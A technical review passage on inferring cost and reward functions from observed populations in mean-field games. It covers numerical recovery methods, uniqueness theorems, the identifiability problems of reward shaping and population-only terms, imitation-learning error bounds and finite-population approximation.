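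Ding and colleagues tested their method on data simulated from the same equations. Without noise, they recovered a metric on a grid with 50 × 50 points in space and 30 in time, and a kernel on a grid with 24 × 24 points in space and 30 in time. In one dimension, they added an independent error at each grid point, drawn uniformly from a range whose width was 0.1, 0.4 or 1 times the norm of the data. If the norm is the root-mean-square value, the errors at the highest noise level had a standard deviation of about 29% of that value.

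They conclude that the method is quite robust to noise, but they show the results in plots and give no error figures. The quality of the recovered metric also depended on the smoothness weight s, which they varied by factors of up to 100,000. The best value depended on the shape of the true metric, so an observer who does not know that metric cannot choose s by comparing results with it. As a partial remedy, they solve the problem repeatedly and update the penalty after each solution. In one test at the highest noise level, this procedure started from a poor weight and recovered about the same metric as a well-chosen weight did.

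Ding and colleagues expect noise because agents may not play optimally and a real population is finite. Independent errors at 1,500 grid points imitate the effect of a finite population better than that of suboptimal play. Such errors largely average out, but a shared habit, such as everyone setting off late, would shift all the data in the same direction and bias the inferred cost.

### Theorems based on measured total costs

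Other researchers have studied whether perfect measurements would determine the cost functions uniquely. Liu, Mou and Zhang (2022) proved the first theorems of this kind in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, a paper with the same title as the later book. They knew of only two earlier studies of the inverse problem, both numerical. One was by Ding and colleagues, and the other recovered a running cost from the density and movement of a population at the boundary of a region.

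The new theorems use the expected total cost u(x, 0) for an agent starting at x as data, instead of behaviour. Both the data and the unknowns changed in later papers, including *Simultaneously Recovering Running Cost and Hamiltonian in Mean Field Games System* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) and *Reconstructing a state-independent cost function in a mean-field game model* (Ren, Soedjak and colleagues, 2024). In the first of these, the Hamiltonian, which describes how much movement reduces an agent's cost, is ½κ(x)|∇u|², where a larger κ means that moving at x has a lower cost.

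| Paper | Measurements | What they determine | Main conditions on the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2022) | Total cost from every starting place, for every initial population | Running and terminal cost together if neither changes over time, or the terminal cost alone if the running cost is known | Both are zero where nobody is present |
| Liu and Zhang | The same, plus u on the boundary at all times, for every initial population and every terminal cost | Running cost and κ | Running cost is zero where nobody is present, or comes from a kernel that averages to zero |
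| Ren and colleagues | Two averages of the total cost, for every initial population close to uniform | Running cost, if it depends only on density | Running cost rises with density near the uniform population |

Except in the kernel case, all these results assume that costs depend analytically on the density at the agent's own position. An analytic function equals its power series, so its derivatives at one density determine it at every other density.

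### How linearisation works

The main tool in the proofs is linearisation, which replaces the two coupled equations with simpler ones that hold for small changes. Liu and colleagues (2022) start from an empty region, where u and μ are both zero. They then add a small population εf(x), where ε is a small number. To first order in ε, the density is εμ₁ and the total cost is εu₁, with

∂μ₁/∂t − Δμ₁ = 0, and μ₁ = f at time 0

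−∂u₁/∂t − Δu₁ = F₁(x) μ₁, and u₁ = G₁(x) μ₁ at time T

F₁ and G₁ are the rates at which the running and terminal costs rise as the first few agents arrive. The first equation no longer contains u₁ because, with so few agents, costs are almost the same everywhere, so agents hardly steer and move mostly at random. The observer can therefore calculate μ₁ in advance, and the measured u₁ depends linearly on F₁ and G₁. The observer can test each component of the unknown functions separately by choosing initial populations f with wave patterns of different wavelengths.

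The next step adds two small populations at once and measures the part of the total cost that depends on both. The first-order quantities are already known, so this part determines the second derivatives of the costs. Continuing in this way gives all the derivatives, and therefore the functions.

Even when the data determine the costs uniquely, real measurements may be too imprecise to recover them. On a circle of length 1 with T = 0.1, noise reduces the effect of a one-wave pattern in G₁ on the initial total cost to 1.9% of what it would be without noise. For a three-wave pattern, the fraction is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The proof works because the remaining effect is never exactly zero, but no instrument could detect one this small. The running cost is easier to recover because agents incur it from the start. A three-wave pattern in F₁ still has about 3% of its noise-free effect.

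### The condition on empty places

Requiring costs to be zero where nobody is present rules out any preference for a place itself. In the two-site game, this would rule out v, the advantage of A when nobody is there, and leave only the crowding term c·m.

Liu and colleagues (2022) show with an example on an infinite line why some such condition is necessary. There is no terminal cost, and the running cost depends on place and time but not on the population. For j = 1 or 2, let

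F = −j·x(2t − T) + j²t²(t − T)²/2

The solution is u = j·x·t(t − T), which is zero at t = 0 for both values of j. Every agent therefore expects a total cost of zero, wherever it starts and whichever running cost applies. But the agents' velocity is j·t(T − t), so they move to the right twice as fast when j = 2 as when j = 1. An observer could therefore distinguish the two cases by watching the crowd, but not from the total costs alone.

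They offer a similar example for the terminal cost, but its functions do not solve the required equation. The 2025 book repeats the example.

### A complete population and two averages

Starting from an empty region raises another difficulty, because a density should add up to 1. Liu and colleagues (2022) allow smaller totals by assuming the region is one of several, with the rest of the population elsewhere and perhaps interacting over the internet. Ren and colleagues consider a total of 1 more natural for many applications and start from a uniform population. Their model has a running cost F(μ) that depends only on density, and no terminal cost.

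For each initial population, the method uses V, the average of u(x, 0) over all places, and W, its average over all agents. If the population is uniform, no place is better than another, so no agent has a reason to move and V = T·F(1), which gives F(1).

The next step is to find the slope F′(1). Take a corridor of length 1 with T = 1, and let the initial density be 1 + εφ(x), where φ(x) = √2 cos(πx). Agents in the crowded half expect a higher total cost, by an amount that depends on how much they dislike crowding. To leading order, u(x, 0) varies as εUφ(x), and W − V = ε²U. When T is long enough for the end of the game to have little influence, as here,

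U ≈ F′(1) / (λ + √(λ(λ + F′(1)))), with λ = π²

Ren and colleagues prove that U always increases with F′(1), so only one value of F′(1) matches the data. Further rounds of linearisation give the higher derivatives.

With ε = 0.1, the density varies between 0.86 and 1.14, and W − V is about 0.00097 if the slope is 2 and 0.00049 if it is 1. If F(1) = 2, the average total cost is about 2, so to distinguish the two slopes the observer would have to detect a difference of about one part in 4,000. Estimating higher derivatives requires even more precision. For example, adding (μ − 1)¹⁰ to the running cost changes it by 10⁻¹⁰ at a density of 1.1, but by 1,024 at a density of 3.

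### Who could measure a total cost?

Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that the running and terminal costs are often unknown, while the total cost can be measured at the end of the game. Their example is a market in which customers know the selling price of a product but not its production cost. In the equations, however, the total cost is the lowest cost that a producer in a given position can expect, which is different from a selling price. The theorems also require this cost for many starting positions and many initial populations of producers.

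The equations assume that agents choose the best response to the costs, so agents must at least act as if they knew them, even though the costs are described as possibly unknown to the agents.

The measurement is most plausible when all costs are in money or time and someone keeps accounts for many agents. A freight company, for example, might record fuel, tolls and delays for its lorries and average them by starting point. Even then, the total includes effort, because with no terminal cost W is the sum of the running costs and the effort costs ½|α|², averaged over the population. According to a preliminary theorem in the book, measurements at the boundary and at the start and end directly determine the population's total running cost. However, the proof leaves out the effort cost, which, when quadratic, is zero only if nobody moves.

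Boundary measurements do not avoid the problem. Cameras at the entrances of a station could measure density there, but Liu and Zhang's theorem requires the remaining cost u at the boundary at every moment. The observer must also vary the terminal cost, perhaps through an exit charge, and observe how the population responds to every possible schedule of charges.

Observed behaviour provides some of the missing information. When the effort cost is ½|α|², agents move with velocity −∇u, so their initial velocities give u(x, 0) up to a constant, which cancels in W − V. In the corridor example, an observer could therefore find F′(1) from how fast people leave the crowded half, without measuring anyone's costs. Only F(1) would remain unknown, and it doesn't affect behaviour.

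Velocities provide less information if the effort cost is also unknown. If movement costs |α|²/(2κ), with the same κ everywhere, the initial velocities depend only on the product κF′(1), so doubling both the crowd's dislike of congestion and its cost of movement doesn't change its behaviour. Measured total costs can separate κ from F′(1) because their units don't depend on the agents' choices. This is why Liu and Zhang can recover the running cost and κ together, whereas Ding and colleagues have to know either the metric or the crowding cost in advance.

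Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the study of these inverse problems as still in its infancy. Their book also covers stationary games, hidden obstacles inside a region and games with several populations. Its last chapter derives stability results, which limit how much a measurement error can change the inferred cost. These results require only a single measurement, which is closer to practical conditions than requiring the total cost for every possible initial population.

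## When is the recovered reward the only one that fits?

Suppose all agents share one reward function, and an observer knows their policy πᴱ, the mean field μᴱ and the transition function exactly. Infinitely many reward functions still fit this single equilibrium. Some of the differences between them are harmless, but others affect what the population would do under new conditions, or whether a change would make it better off.

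If agents always take a best action, even a constant reward fits their policy, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Agents who value randomness reveal more about their reward, because the probability of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others. From here on, the agents are in an entropy-regularised equilibrium with weight β on entropy, and β = 1 in the two-site game unless stated otherwise.

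With n states and k actions, the reward at μᴱ consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k−1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward at μᴱ, without counting its values at other mean fields.

### Potential-based shaping

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe all the rewards that fit one policy in a single environment. In the notation used here, they are

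r(s, a, μᴱ) = β ln πᴱ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, μᴱ) V(s′)

where V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, and V is then the value function of an agent with that reward. The formula comes from solving the best-response policy, π = exp((Q − V)/β), for the reward inside Q. Behaviour therefore gives no direct information about V, and someone who knew both the policy and V would know the reward completely.

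Any two of these rewards differ by a shaping term:

r′(s, a, μ) = r(s, a, μ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, μ) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ is called a potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s) subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the policy.

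Suppose agents in the two-site game receive a site's reward when they choose it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We then add a bonus of 0.9 for choosing A and a penalty of 1 in the next period for being there. When the agent chooses, the penalty is discounted to 0.9, so it cancels the bonus and the share of agents at A stays at 0.60.

The cancellation fails if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, the later charge is worth only 0.5, and choosing A brings a net bonus of 0.4. An observer who had fitted the shaped reward would predict a share of 0.66, but the true reward still gives 0.60. A change in the transition function can cause a similar error. The shaping term is harmless under any transition function if the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches. But a fitted reward r(s, a) contains an average over next states under the old transition function, and this average is wrong under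 a new one.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can rule out shaping. The expected next value of the potential Φ must then be the same for every action, which forces Φ to be constant if the actions differ enough in where they lead. The single-agent method behind Mean-Field Adversarial IRL relies on a result of this kind. Chen and colleagues (2021) kept that method's shaping network but let the reward network depend on the action too, so the reward network can also contain a shaping term.

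### Terms that depend only on the population

Let C(μ) be any function of the mean field, and consider

r′(s, a, μ) = r(s, a, μ) + C(μ)

For a given flow, replacing r with r′ = r + C(μ) adds Σₜ γᵗ C(μₜ) to an agent's total reward whatever policy it follows. The two rewards therefore have the same best responses to every flow and the same equilibria. Changing the discount factor, the transitions or the starting distribution does not help distinguish them, because the extra term still adds the same amount to every policy's total reward.

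The investment game of Chen and colleagues (2022) contains such a term. A firm with product quality s receives

r = 0.3·s/10 − c⟨μ⟩ − 0.2a

where ⟨μ⟩ is the average quality in the market, a is 1 if the firm invests, and c = 0.2. Firms do respond to ⟨μ⟩, because an investment improves a product only about half as much once the average reaches a threshold. But this effect works through the transition function, which the observer already knows. The firms' behaviour does not show whether a high average also harms them directly, and c = 0 or c = −0.2 would fit just as well.

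A regulator would need to know c, because the same records could support either a tax on investment or a subsidy for it. As we saw, a planner would let no firm invest if c = 0.2. If c = −0.2, every firm would gain from a higher average quality.

A population-only term can even turn an overcrowded equilibrium into a social optimum. In the two-site game with v = 1.605 and c = 2, suppose everyone also receives m², wherever they are, because activity at A benefits the whole population. The share at A remains 0.60. The average reward plus entropy is now

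m(1.605 − 2m) + m² + H(m) = 1.605m − m² + H(m)

and its maximum is at m = 0.60. Without the m² term, a charge of 0.90 for using A would have produced the optimum. With it, the same charge would make the population worse off.

Only terms that no agent can influence are undetectable from behaviour in this way. In the malware game, the loss x·μ_av affects behaviour because it depends on the agent's own severity x, which the agent can reduce by a repair. Altruistic agents would also respond to C(μ), with the complications already described.

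### One equilibrium shows one mean field

An observer of a stationary equilibrium sees how agents choose at μᴱ and at no other mean field. Any function g can be added to the reward,

r′(s, a, μ) = r(s, a, μ) + g(s, a, μ), with g(s, a, μᴱ) = 0

and the equilibrium remains an equilibrium. The exploitability condition in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* has the same limitation, since it evaluates the reward only at the observed distribution. The paper points out that a table cannot hold such a reward even when states and actions are finite, because there are infinitely many distributions, so one has to choose a class of functions. That choice then determines what the fitted reward implies about crowds that nobody has observed.

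In the two-site game, as we saw, a constant share of 0.6 determines only that v − 0.6c = 0.405. Suppose a subsidy then adds 0.5 to the value of B. The new share solves

ln(m/(1−m)) = v − 0.5 − c·m

and each candidate gives a different answer:

| c | v | Share at A before the subsidy | Share at A after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −3.195 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| −2 | −0.795 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
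| 2 | 1.605 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 6.405 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The more agents dislike crowding, the less the subsidy moves them, because each agent that leaves A makes A more attractive to the rest. If c is negative, each departure makes A less attractive, which leads more agents to leave.

A second observation therefore determines c. Write L(m) for ln(m/(1−m)), and let m₁ and m₂ be the shares before and after. Subtracting one equilibrium equation from the other gives

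c = [0.5 − L(m₁) + L(m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)

With m₁ = 0.600 and m₂ = 0.518, this gives c = 2 up to rounding.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the shares. If the observer records 10,000 independent choices before the subsidy and 10,000 after it, the standard error of c is still about 0.5. A subsidy of 2 would reduce it to about 0.14 by moving the shares much further apart.

The calculation also assumes that crowding has a linear effect. The two observations show only that A's advantage is 0.405 when m = 0.60 and 0.570 when m = 0.518. A reward difference of 1.05 − 1.78m² also fits both, but implies that an empty site A is worth 1.05 more than B instead of 1.605. Each additional subsidy of a different size would reveal one more point on the curve.

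### The scale of rewards and the amount of randomness

As we saw with the adversarial method, multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number κ leaves behaviour unchanged:

exp(κQ/κβ) = exp(Q/β)

This is harmless as long as the unit of reward has no meaning. A subsidy gives the unit a meaning, because the observer then has to compare money with the agents' preferences. The two-site calculation assumed that a subsidy of 0.5 was worth exactly 0.5 units of reward to agents with β = 1.

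If β is unknown, crowding is hard to distinguish from carelessness, since both weaken the response to a subsidy. A population with c = 0, β = 1.5 and v = 0.608 has 60% of its agents at A, like the population with c = 2 and β = 1. After the subsidy of 0.5 for B, both populations have 52% at A, and the exact shares differ by less than 0.001. A subsidy of 2 leaves 28% at A in both. Even a subsidy of 5 separates them only slightly, leaving 5% at A if agents are careless and 3% if they dislike crowds.

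Paying only a few agents distinguishes the two explanations. If a test group is too small to affect the mean field, its members respond to the subsidy while the share of the population at A stays at 60%. Their probability of choosing A is 0.48 if β = 1 and 0.52 if β = 1.5, whatever the value of c. The observer can determine β from the test group and then find c by paying everyone.

### Several equilibria under one reward

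Let E(r) be the set of all equilibria under the reward function r. An observed equilibrium shows only that

(μᴱ, πᴱ) ∈ E(r)

and the set may contain others. For inference, this causes trouble mainly if the method computes an equilibrium for every candidate reward, because the program may find a different member of the set and reject the true reward. Fixing the mean field at its observed value, as most methods do, avoids the problem.

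Multiple equilibria become a problem again when the observer uses the reward to make predictions. With c = −6 and v = −3.195, the shares 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90 are all equilibria, and the reward alone doesn't determine which will occur.

Chen and colleagues (2021) assume a unique equilibrium. A large β would guarantee one, but rescaling the rewards so that β = 1 does not remove additional equilibria. In the two-site game, the population with c = −6 has three equilibria at β = 1, and it has the same three if both β and the rewards double. The assumption therefore restricts the rewards to which the method applies.

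The population's behaviour away from equilibrium can narrow the range of candidate rewards. Suppose all agents react to the previous round's crowd. With c = −6, a small rise in the share above 0.60 would grow, at first by 44% a round, until the share reached 0.90. With c = 10, a small disturbance would reverse direction and more than double each round. If the share returns to 0.60 after small disturbances, c must lie between about −4.2 and 4.2.

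Multiple equilibria can also help identify the reward function. Suppose two towns have the same reward function, with 7% of agents at A in one and 93% in the other. Their equilibrium equations have different values of m, so together they determine v = −3 and c = −6 without any subsidy. But the observer has to be sure that the towns share a reward function. The same percentages would arise if nobody cared about crowds and the towns had different tastes, with v = −2.58 in one and 2.58 in the other.

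### What a second environment reveals to an observer of single agents

For a single agent, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that a second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity. The observer needs the policies of two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy leaves a separate value function undetermined, but both must lead to the same reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping: the reward remains ambiguous if some potential Φ in one environment and some potential Ψ in the other change it in exactly the same way. In symbols, this means that

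Φ(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) = Ψ(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′)

for every state and action. Constant functions always solve these equations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one constant function, and in that case the data determine the reward up to an added constant.

The reason this works is easiest to see when only the discount factor differs. Subtracting the equations for any two actions shows that γ₁Φ − γ₂Ψ has the same expected next value under both. If the actions differ enough in where they lead, this is possible only if γ₁Φ − γ₂Ψ is constant. The original equation then makes Φ − Ψ constant too, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both potentials must be constant.

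Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the definition into a test a computer can run in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of Φ and Ψ into a matrix with one row for each state-action pair. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For two discount factors in one environment, the condition reduces to requiring that the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1. The two-site game satisfies this condition because the choice of site determines the next state.

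In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 squares where the observed agents moved at random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Passing the test does not ensure an accurate reward estimate from finite data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch warn that the equations may be poorly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the reward.

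An observer who can design the environments may need only a few to recover the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which an observer can remove by watching behaviour in more environments. Their algorithm recovers a reward defined on d states to within ε using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), if the observer can choose any environment. The scale of the reward also remains undetermined, because their agents do not value randomness.

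A deadline can take the place of a second environment. In the last period, agents consider only the immediate reward and any known final payment. One period earlier, they also consider the value of the state they will reach, so that value can be inferred from how their choices change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that a deadline identifies a reward that does not change over time, up to a constant, if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits. In a game structured like the two-site game, two periods are enough if the crowd is the same in both.

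### Variables that an agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, no number of observed agents in different environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. They call this part an exogenous variable, and give the weather and stock market fluctuations as examples.

Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, and the observer sees the firm's policy at two levels of volatility. Identifying the reward would require a certain matrix to have rank 799, but its rank is 552. The rewards that fit these data still all lead to the correct policy at a third, much higher level of volatility. Rolland and colleagues give a separate rank test for whether such a prediction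 is reliable.

The reward can also be identified exactly if we assume that it is a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and investment. This assumption excludes any reward that depends only on productivity, and the firm's choices cannot reveal that kind of term.

The mean field in a mean-field game is exogenous to any single agent. The negative result therefore covers the invisible term C(μ) when we apply it to a state made up of the agent's own state and the mean field.

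### Which theorems still apply when the crowd reacts

With the mean field held at μᴱ, each agent faces an ordinary decision problem, so the formula for all fitting rewards applies unchanged. The theorems about two environments also apply if the mean field is the same in both. An observer could arrange this with a small test group, for example by giving a few drivers a faster vehicle while traffic stays as it was. This would identify r(s, a, μᴱ) up to a constant, but would give no information about the reward at other mean fields.

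If the whole population moves to a new environment, its mean field usually changes too. The observer sees choices under r(s, a, μ₁) in one environment and under r(s, a, μ₂) in the other. For the theorem, these are two different reward functions. Together they contain 2nk unknown numbers, and the two policies supply only 2n(k−1), so 2n remain free and the new environment removes none of the ambiguity. The theorem about deadlines has the same difficulty whenever the mean field changes between periods.

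The way out is to link the rewards at different mean fields. Suppose that r(s, a, μ) = Σⱼ θⱼ fⱼ(s, a, μ) with known features fⱼ. Each environment i then gives the equations

Σⱼ θⱼ fⱼ(s, a, μᵢ) − Vᵢ(s) + γᵢ Σ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a, μᵢ) Vᵢ(s′) = β ln πᵢ(a | s)

which are linear in the weights θ and the value functions V₁ and V₂. This is a direct adaptation of Rolland and colleagues' result for known features. The weights are unique if and only if no non-zero θ solves the same equations, for some V₁ and V₂, with zeros on the right-hand side. For the two-site game, with v and c as the weights, this happens as soon as the two equilibria have different shares at A.

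The recovered reward is never unique if one of the features depends only on the mean field, such as ⟨μ⟩ in the investment game, because adding a constant to each Vᵢ can offset that feature exactly. An observer who leaves the feature out will get a unique answer, but only by assuming that the firms' reward has no such term.

Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) depend on similar assumptions when they prove that equilibrium behaviour determines altruism and labour cost. Their cost function has no place for the terms that shaping would add, such as effort multiplied by wealth. The regulator's known charge on wealth, c_x, supplies the unit. The formula for the labour cost is

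c_α = b_α² c_x / (ρ² − b_x²)

where ρ comes from the slope of the observed strategy, so a regulator who assumed twice the true c_x would infer twice the true labour cost. They write that identifiability for mean-field inverse problems in general "remains to be explored in detail".

### Data that can settle each ambiguity

| Source of ambiguity | Data that can resolve it |
|---|---|
| Shaping | A small test group with another discount factor or other transitions, while the crowd stays the same |
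| One observed mean field | A known change that moves the whole population, or several equilibria under the same reward, together with an assumed form for the reward |
| Scale against randomness | A known payment to a small test group, with the payment as the unit of reward |
| Several equilibria | The population's starting point and how it adjusts, which help to predict the equilibrium that follows |
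| Population-only terms | No equilibrium behaviour of selfish agents in the same game |

To find a population-only term, the observer has to measure how well off agents are. The theorems on measured total costs assume such data. If the observer knew both the value function and the policy, the formula for fitting rewards would give the whole reward at the observed mean field, including C(μ).

Alternatively, the observer could study a larger game in which agents choose their population. If firms can pay to move between markets that differ only in their average quality, ⟨μ⟩, they can choose which ⟨μ⟩ they face. The amount they would pay to move would show how much they mind it.

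## Why infer a reward instead of copying the observed policy?

An observer who only wants to reproduce a population's behaviour under the same conditions does not need its reward function and can instead record how often agents take each action in each state, then imitate those frequencies. Researchers call this imitation learning, and Alkır and colleagues note that it is often computationally simpler than inferring a reward. A reward function is useful when the rules or the dynamics change, because the observer can use it to work out how agents would respond.

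In the two-site game, the copied policy is to choose A with probability 0.6. After the subsidy of 0.5 for B, it still predicts that 60% of agents will be at A, while the true share is 52%. An inferred reward can be quite wrong and still predict the new share more accurately. Among the rewards that fit a constant share of 0.6, any with c above about −1 is more accurate than the copied policy, although a strongly negative c is much less accurate.

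### The Nash imitation gap

Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, analyse two ways of copying. Behavioural cloning fits the action probabilities directly. Its error ε is the largest value over time of

Σₛ μᴱₜ(s) Σₐ |πᴬₜ(a | s) − πᴱₜ(a | s)|

where πᴬ is the copy. Adversarial imitation instead matches how often agents visit each state and take each action there. It trains an artificial reward to detect differences between the copy and the original. This reward can change at every step and need not depend on the population, so it is not an estimate of what the agents want.

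Earlier work had asked how a single imitator would fare among the original agents. Ramponi and colleagues ask what happens if the whole population adopts the copy. They define the Nash imitation gap as

max over π of J(μᴬ, π) − J(μᴬ, πᴬ)

where μᴬ is the flow that the copy itself produces. This is the copy's exploitability, and it is zero exactly when the copy is an equilibrium policy.

Suppose first that the population affects rewards but not transitions, as in the two-site game. Over T steps, the gap for behavioural cloning is at most T²(r_max + 2L_r)ε, where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward and L_r limits how fast rewards change with the mean field. The bound for adversarial imitation has T instead of T² and uses that method's own error instead of ε. Both bounds grow with T as they do for a single agent.

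### How errors compound

If transitions also depend on the population, the bound for behavioural cloning becomes

[T² r_max + 2(1 + L_P)ᵀ (L_r + r_max)/L_P²] ε

where L_P limits how fast transition probabilities change with the mean field. The exponential factor comes from a single step in the proof. Let δₜ be the total difference between μᴬ and μᴱ at time t, summed over states. Then

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + ε + L_P δₜ

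Here δₜ accounts for agents who are already in the wrong state, ε for new mistakes in their choices, and L_P δₜ for agents who choose correctly but end up in the wrong state because the crowd around them is different. After 50 steps, the bound on δ is 50ε without this last effect and about 1,164ε with L_P = 0.1. In the second case, an error of ε = 0.01 makes the bound uninformative after 32 steps, since δ can never exceed 2.

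Ramponi and colleagues know of no matching lower bound for the gap, but their test game shows that δ can grow this fast. Agents start in a good state with a reward of 0 and may fall permanently into a bad state with a reward of −1. One action always leads to the bad state. An agent who takes the safe action falls with a probability proportional to the share of the population already in the bad state. In the observed equilibrium, everyone takes the safe action and nobody falls.

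Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1 and the copy takes the wrong action one time in 1,000. The share of agents still in the good state after t steps is then 0.999^(2ᵗ − 1). After 10 steps, 64% of agents have fallen, compared with 1% if falling did not depend on the crowd.

The paper miscalculates the Nash imitation gap in this game by equating it with the population's total loss, which is about 40 over 50 steps in this example. The two would be equal if an agent that never made a mistake could stay in the good state, but the crowd causes that agent to enter the bad state too. By the paper's definition, the gap is only about 0.04. Almost everyone ends up in the bad state, but no agent could gain much by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. A small gap therefore does not guarantee that the copied policy reproduces the observed population.

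### Matching the crowd that the copy produces

Earlier adversarial methods, including those of Chen and colleagues, hold the crowd at μᴱ while they train the copy. Ramponi and colleagues show that the bound for this approach is still exponential in T. They propose measuring the error ε′ in the population that forms when everyone uses the copy. The gap is then at most

[(2L_r + r_max)T + 3L_P r_max T²] ε′

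which grows only quadratically. Nothing compounds in this proof because ε′ already limits δ at every step.

Training the copy then becomes a mean-field control problem, because changing the policy also changes the crowd. Ramponi and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work. The new bound also does not improve a copy that has already been trained, though ε′ can reveal that the copy fails. In the test game, the copy with one mistake in 1,000 has ε = 0.002, but its ε′ approaches 2.

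### Copying a population that faces shocks

A copied policy can also depend on the state of the population, called the mean field. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies populations subject to common noise, meaning random shocks that hit many agents at once. It compares copied policies that observe the mean field with ones that ignore it.

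The exponential factor for behavioural cloning is now (1 + L_P + L_E)ᵀ, where L_E bounds how strongly the policy responds to the mean field. The guarantee is much better for a single imitator among the original agents, whose reward differs from theirs by at most T² r_max ε, however strongly the crowd affects transitions. These theorems bound the loss for a given imitation error, but not the number of trajectories an observer needs to reach that error.

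Lambrecht and Laurière tested three simulated games: a choice between two congested alternatives, a beach bar that becomes less appealing when crowded, and two night clubs whose visitors like company. They ran each game five times at each of 25 parameter settings. The population-aware copies did better throughout, although their advantage in reward was less clear in the night-club game.

In the two-site game, suppose a shock puts 90% of agents at A. They will next choose A with probability 0.45, but a copied policy that ignores the crowd will still choose it with probability 0.60. A copied policy that responds to the crowd can match the 0.45 if the record contains similar crowds, but it cannot predict the effect of a subsidy. The same shocks let an observer separate v from c and infer a reward that can be used to predict that effect.

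### How large does the population have to be?

Copying and reward inference both treat the population as infinite. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) calculates how much an agent could gain by deviating from the mean-field policy in a game with N agents. The calculation assumes that the agents are symmetric, as in any mean-field game, and that small changes in their distribution cause only small changes in rewards and transitions.

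Under these conditions, the possible gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so the bound is about 32 times smaller for 100,000 agents than for 100. The bound also has a constant factor, which in a game with T steps grows exponentially with T if the population update can enlarge differences between distributions. For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues assume that the update never enlarges these differences, and the constant is then proportional to 1/(1−γ)³.

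They also prove that some games need a population that grows exponentially with T. In their six-state example, the mean-field equilibrium keeps half the population on each side at every second step. A finite population starts with a random imbalance of about 1/√N, which grows fivefold every two steps until all agents are on one side. In a stationary version with γ = 0.99, increasing the population from 100 to 100,000 agents reduces the lower bound on the possible gain by only about 10%.

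The table compares this example with the two-site game, where each agent chooses A with probability 0.6. The step counts are rough because they leave out constant factors.

| Agents | Typical fluctuation in the share at A | Fall in A's value caused by one agent's own choice | Steps before the six-state game leaves its equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.0008 | 4 |
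| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.000008 | 7 |

In the two-site game, the share at A fluctuates in proportion to 1/√N, but an agent's incentives differ from those in the infinite game only in proportion to 1/N. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) proves the same two rates for a financial game.

Convergence can also be slower. *A rank based mean field game in the strong formulation* (2016) obtains an error of order N^(−α/2), where α measures how smoothly the reward depends on an agent's rank. If the reward is merely continuous, the paper proves convergence but gives no rate. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) likewise shows that a large enough population always exists but does not specify how large.

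All these results show that a mean-field equilibrium is approximately an equilibrium in a finite population. An observer needs the converse, because the data come from a finite population, whose equilibrium may have no mean-field counterpart. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with an added option to punish. The threat of punishment sustains an equilibrium that leaves the players better off than any mean-field equilibrium does. In an infinite population the threat disappears, because one agent's defection does not change the distribution that the others observe. An observer who applied the mean-field model to these players could mistake fear of punishment for a preference for cooperation.

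### Sampling error in the mean field

Finite-population error depends on how well the infinite model describes the agents, whereas sampling error depends on how accurately the observer measures them. If a population has 100,000 agents and the observer records the choices of 100, the model may be excellent, but the estimated share at A still has a standard error of about 0.05. If the population has only 100 agents and the observer records them all, the observer knows the share in that round exactly, but it is still a noisy estimate of the equilibrium share. Recording more rounds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the infinite model more accurate.

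The number of records can also overstate the amount of information. Anahtarci and colleagues propose estimating the mean field by averaging state frequencies over time and over trajectories. If agents at the two sites reconsider their choice only once every 20 periods on average, 100 consecutive records of one agent carry about as much information as three independent ones. With common noise, recording more agents in the same round does not average out that round's shock.

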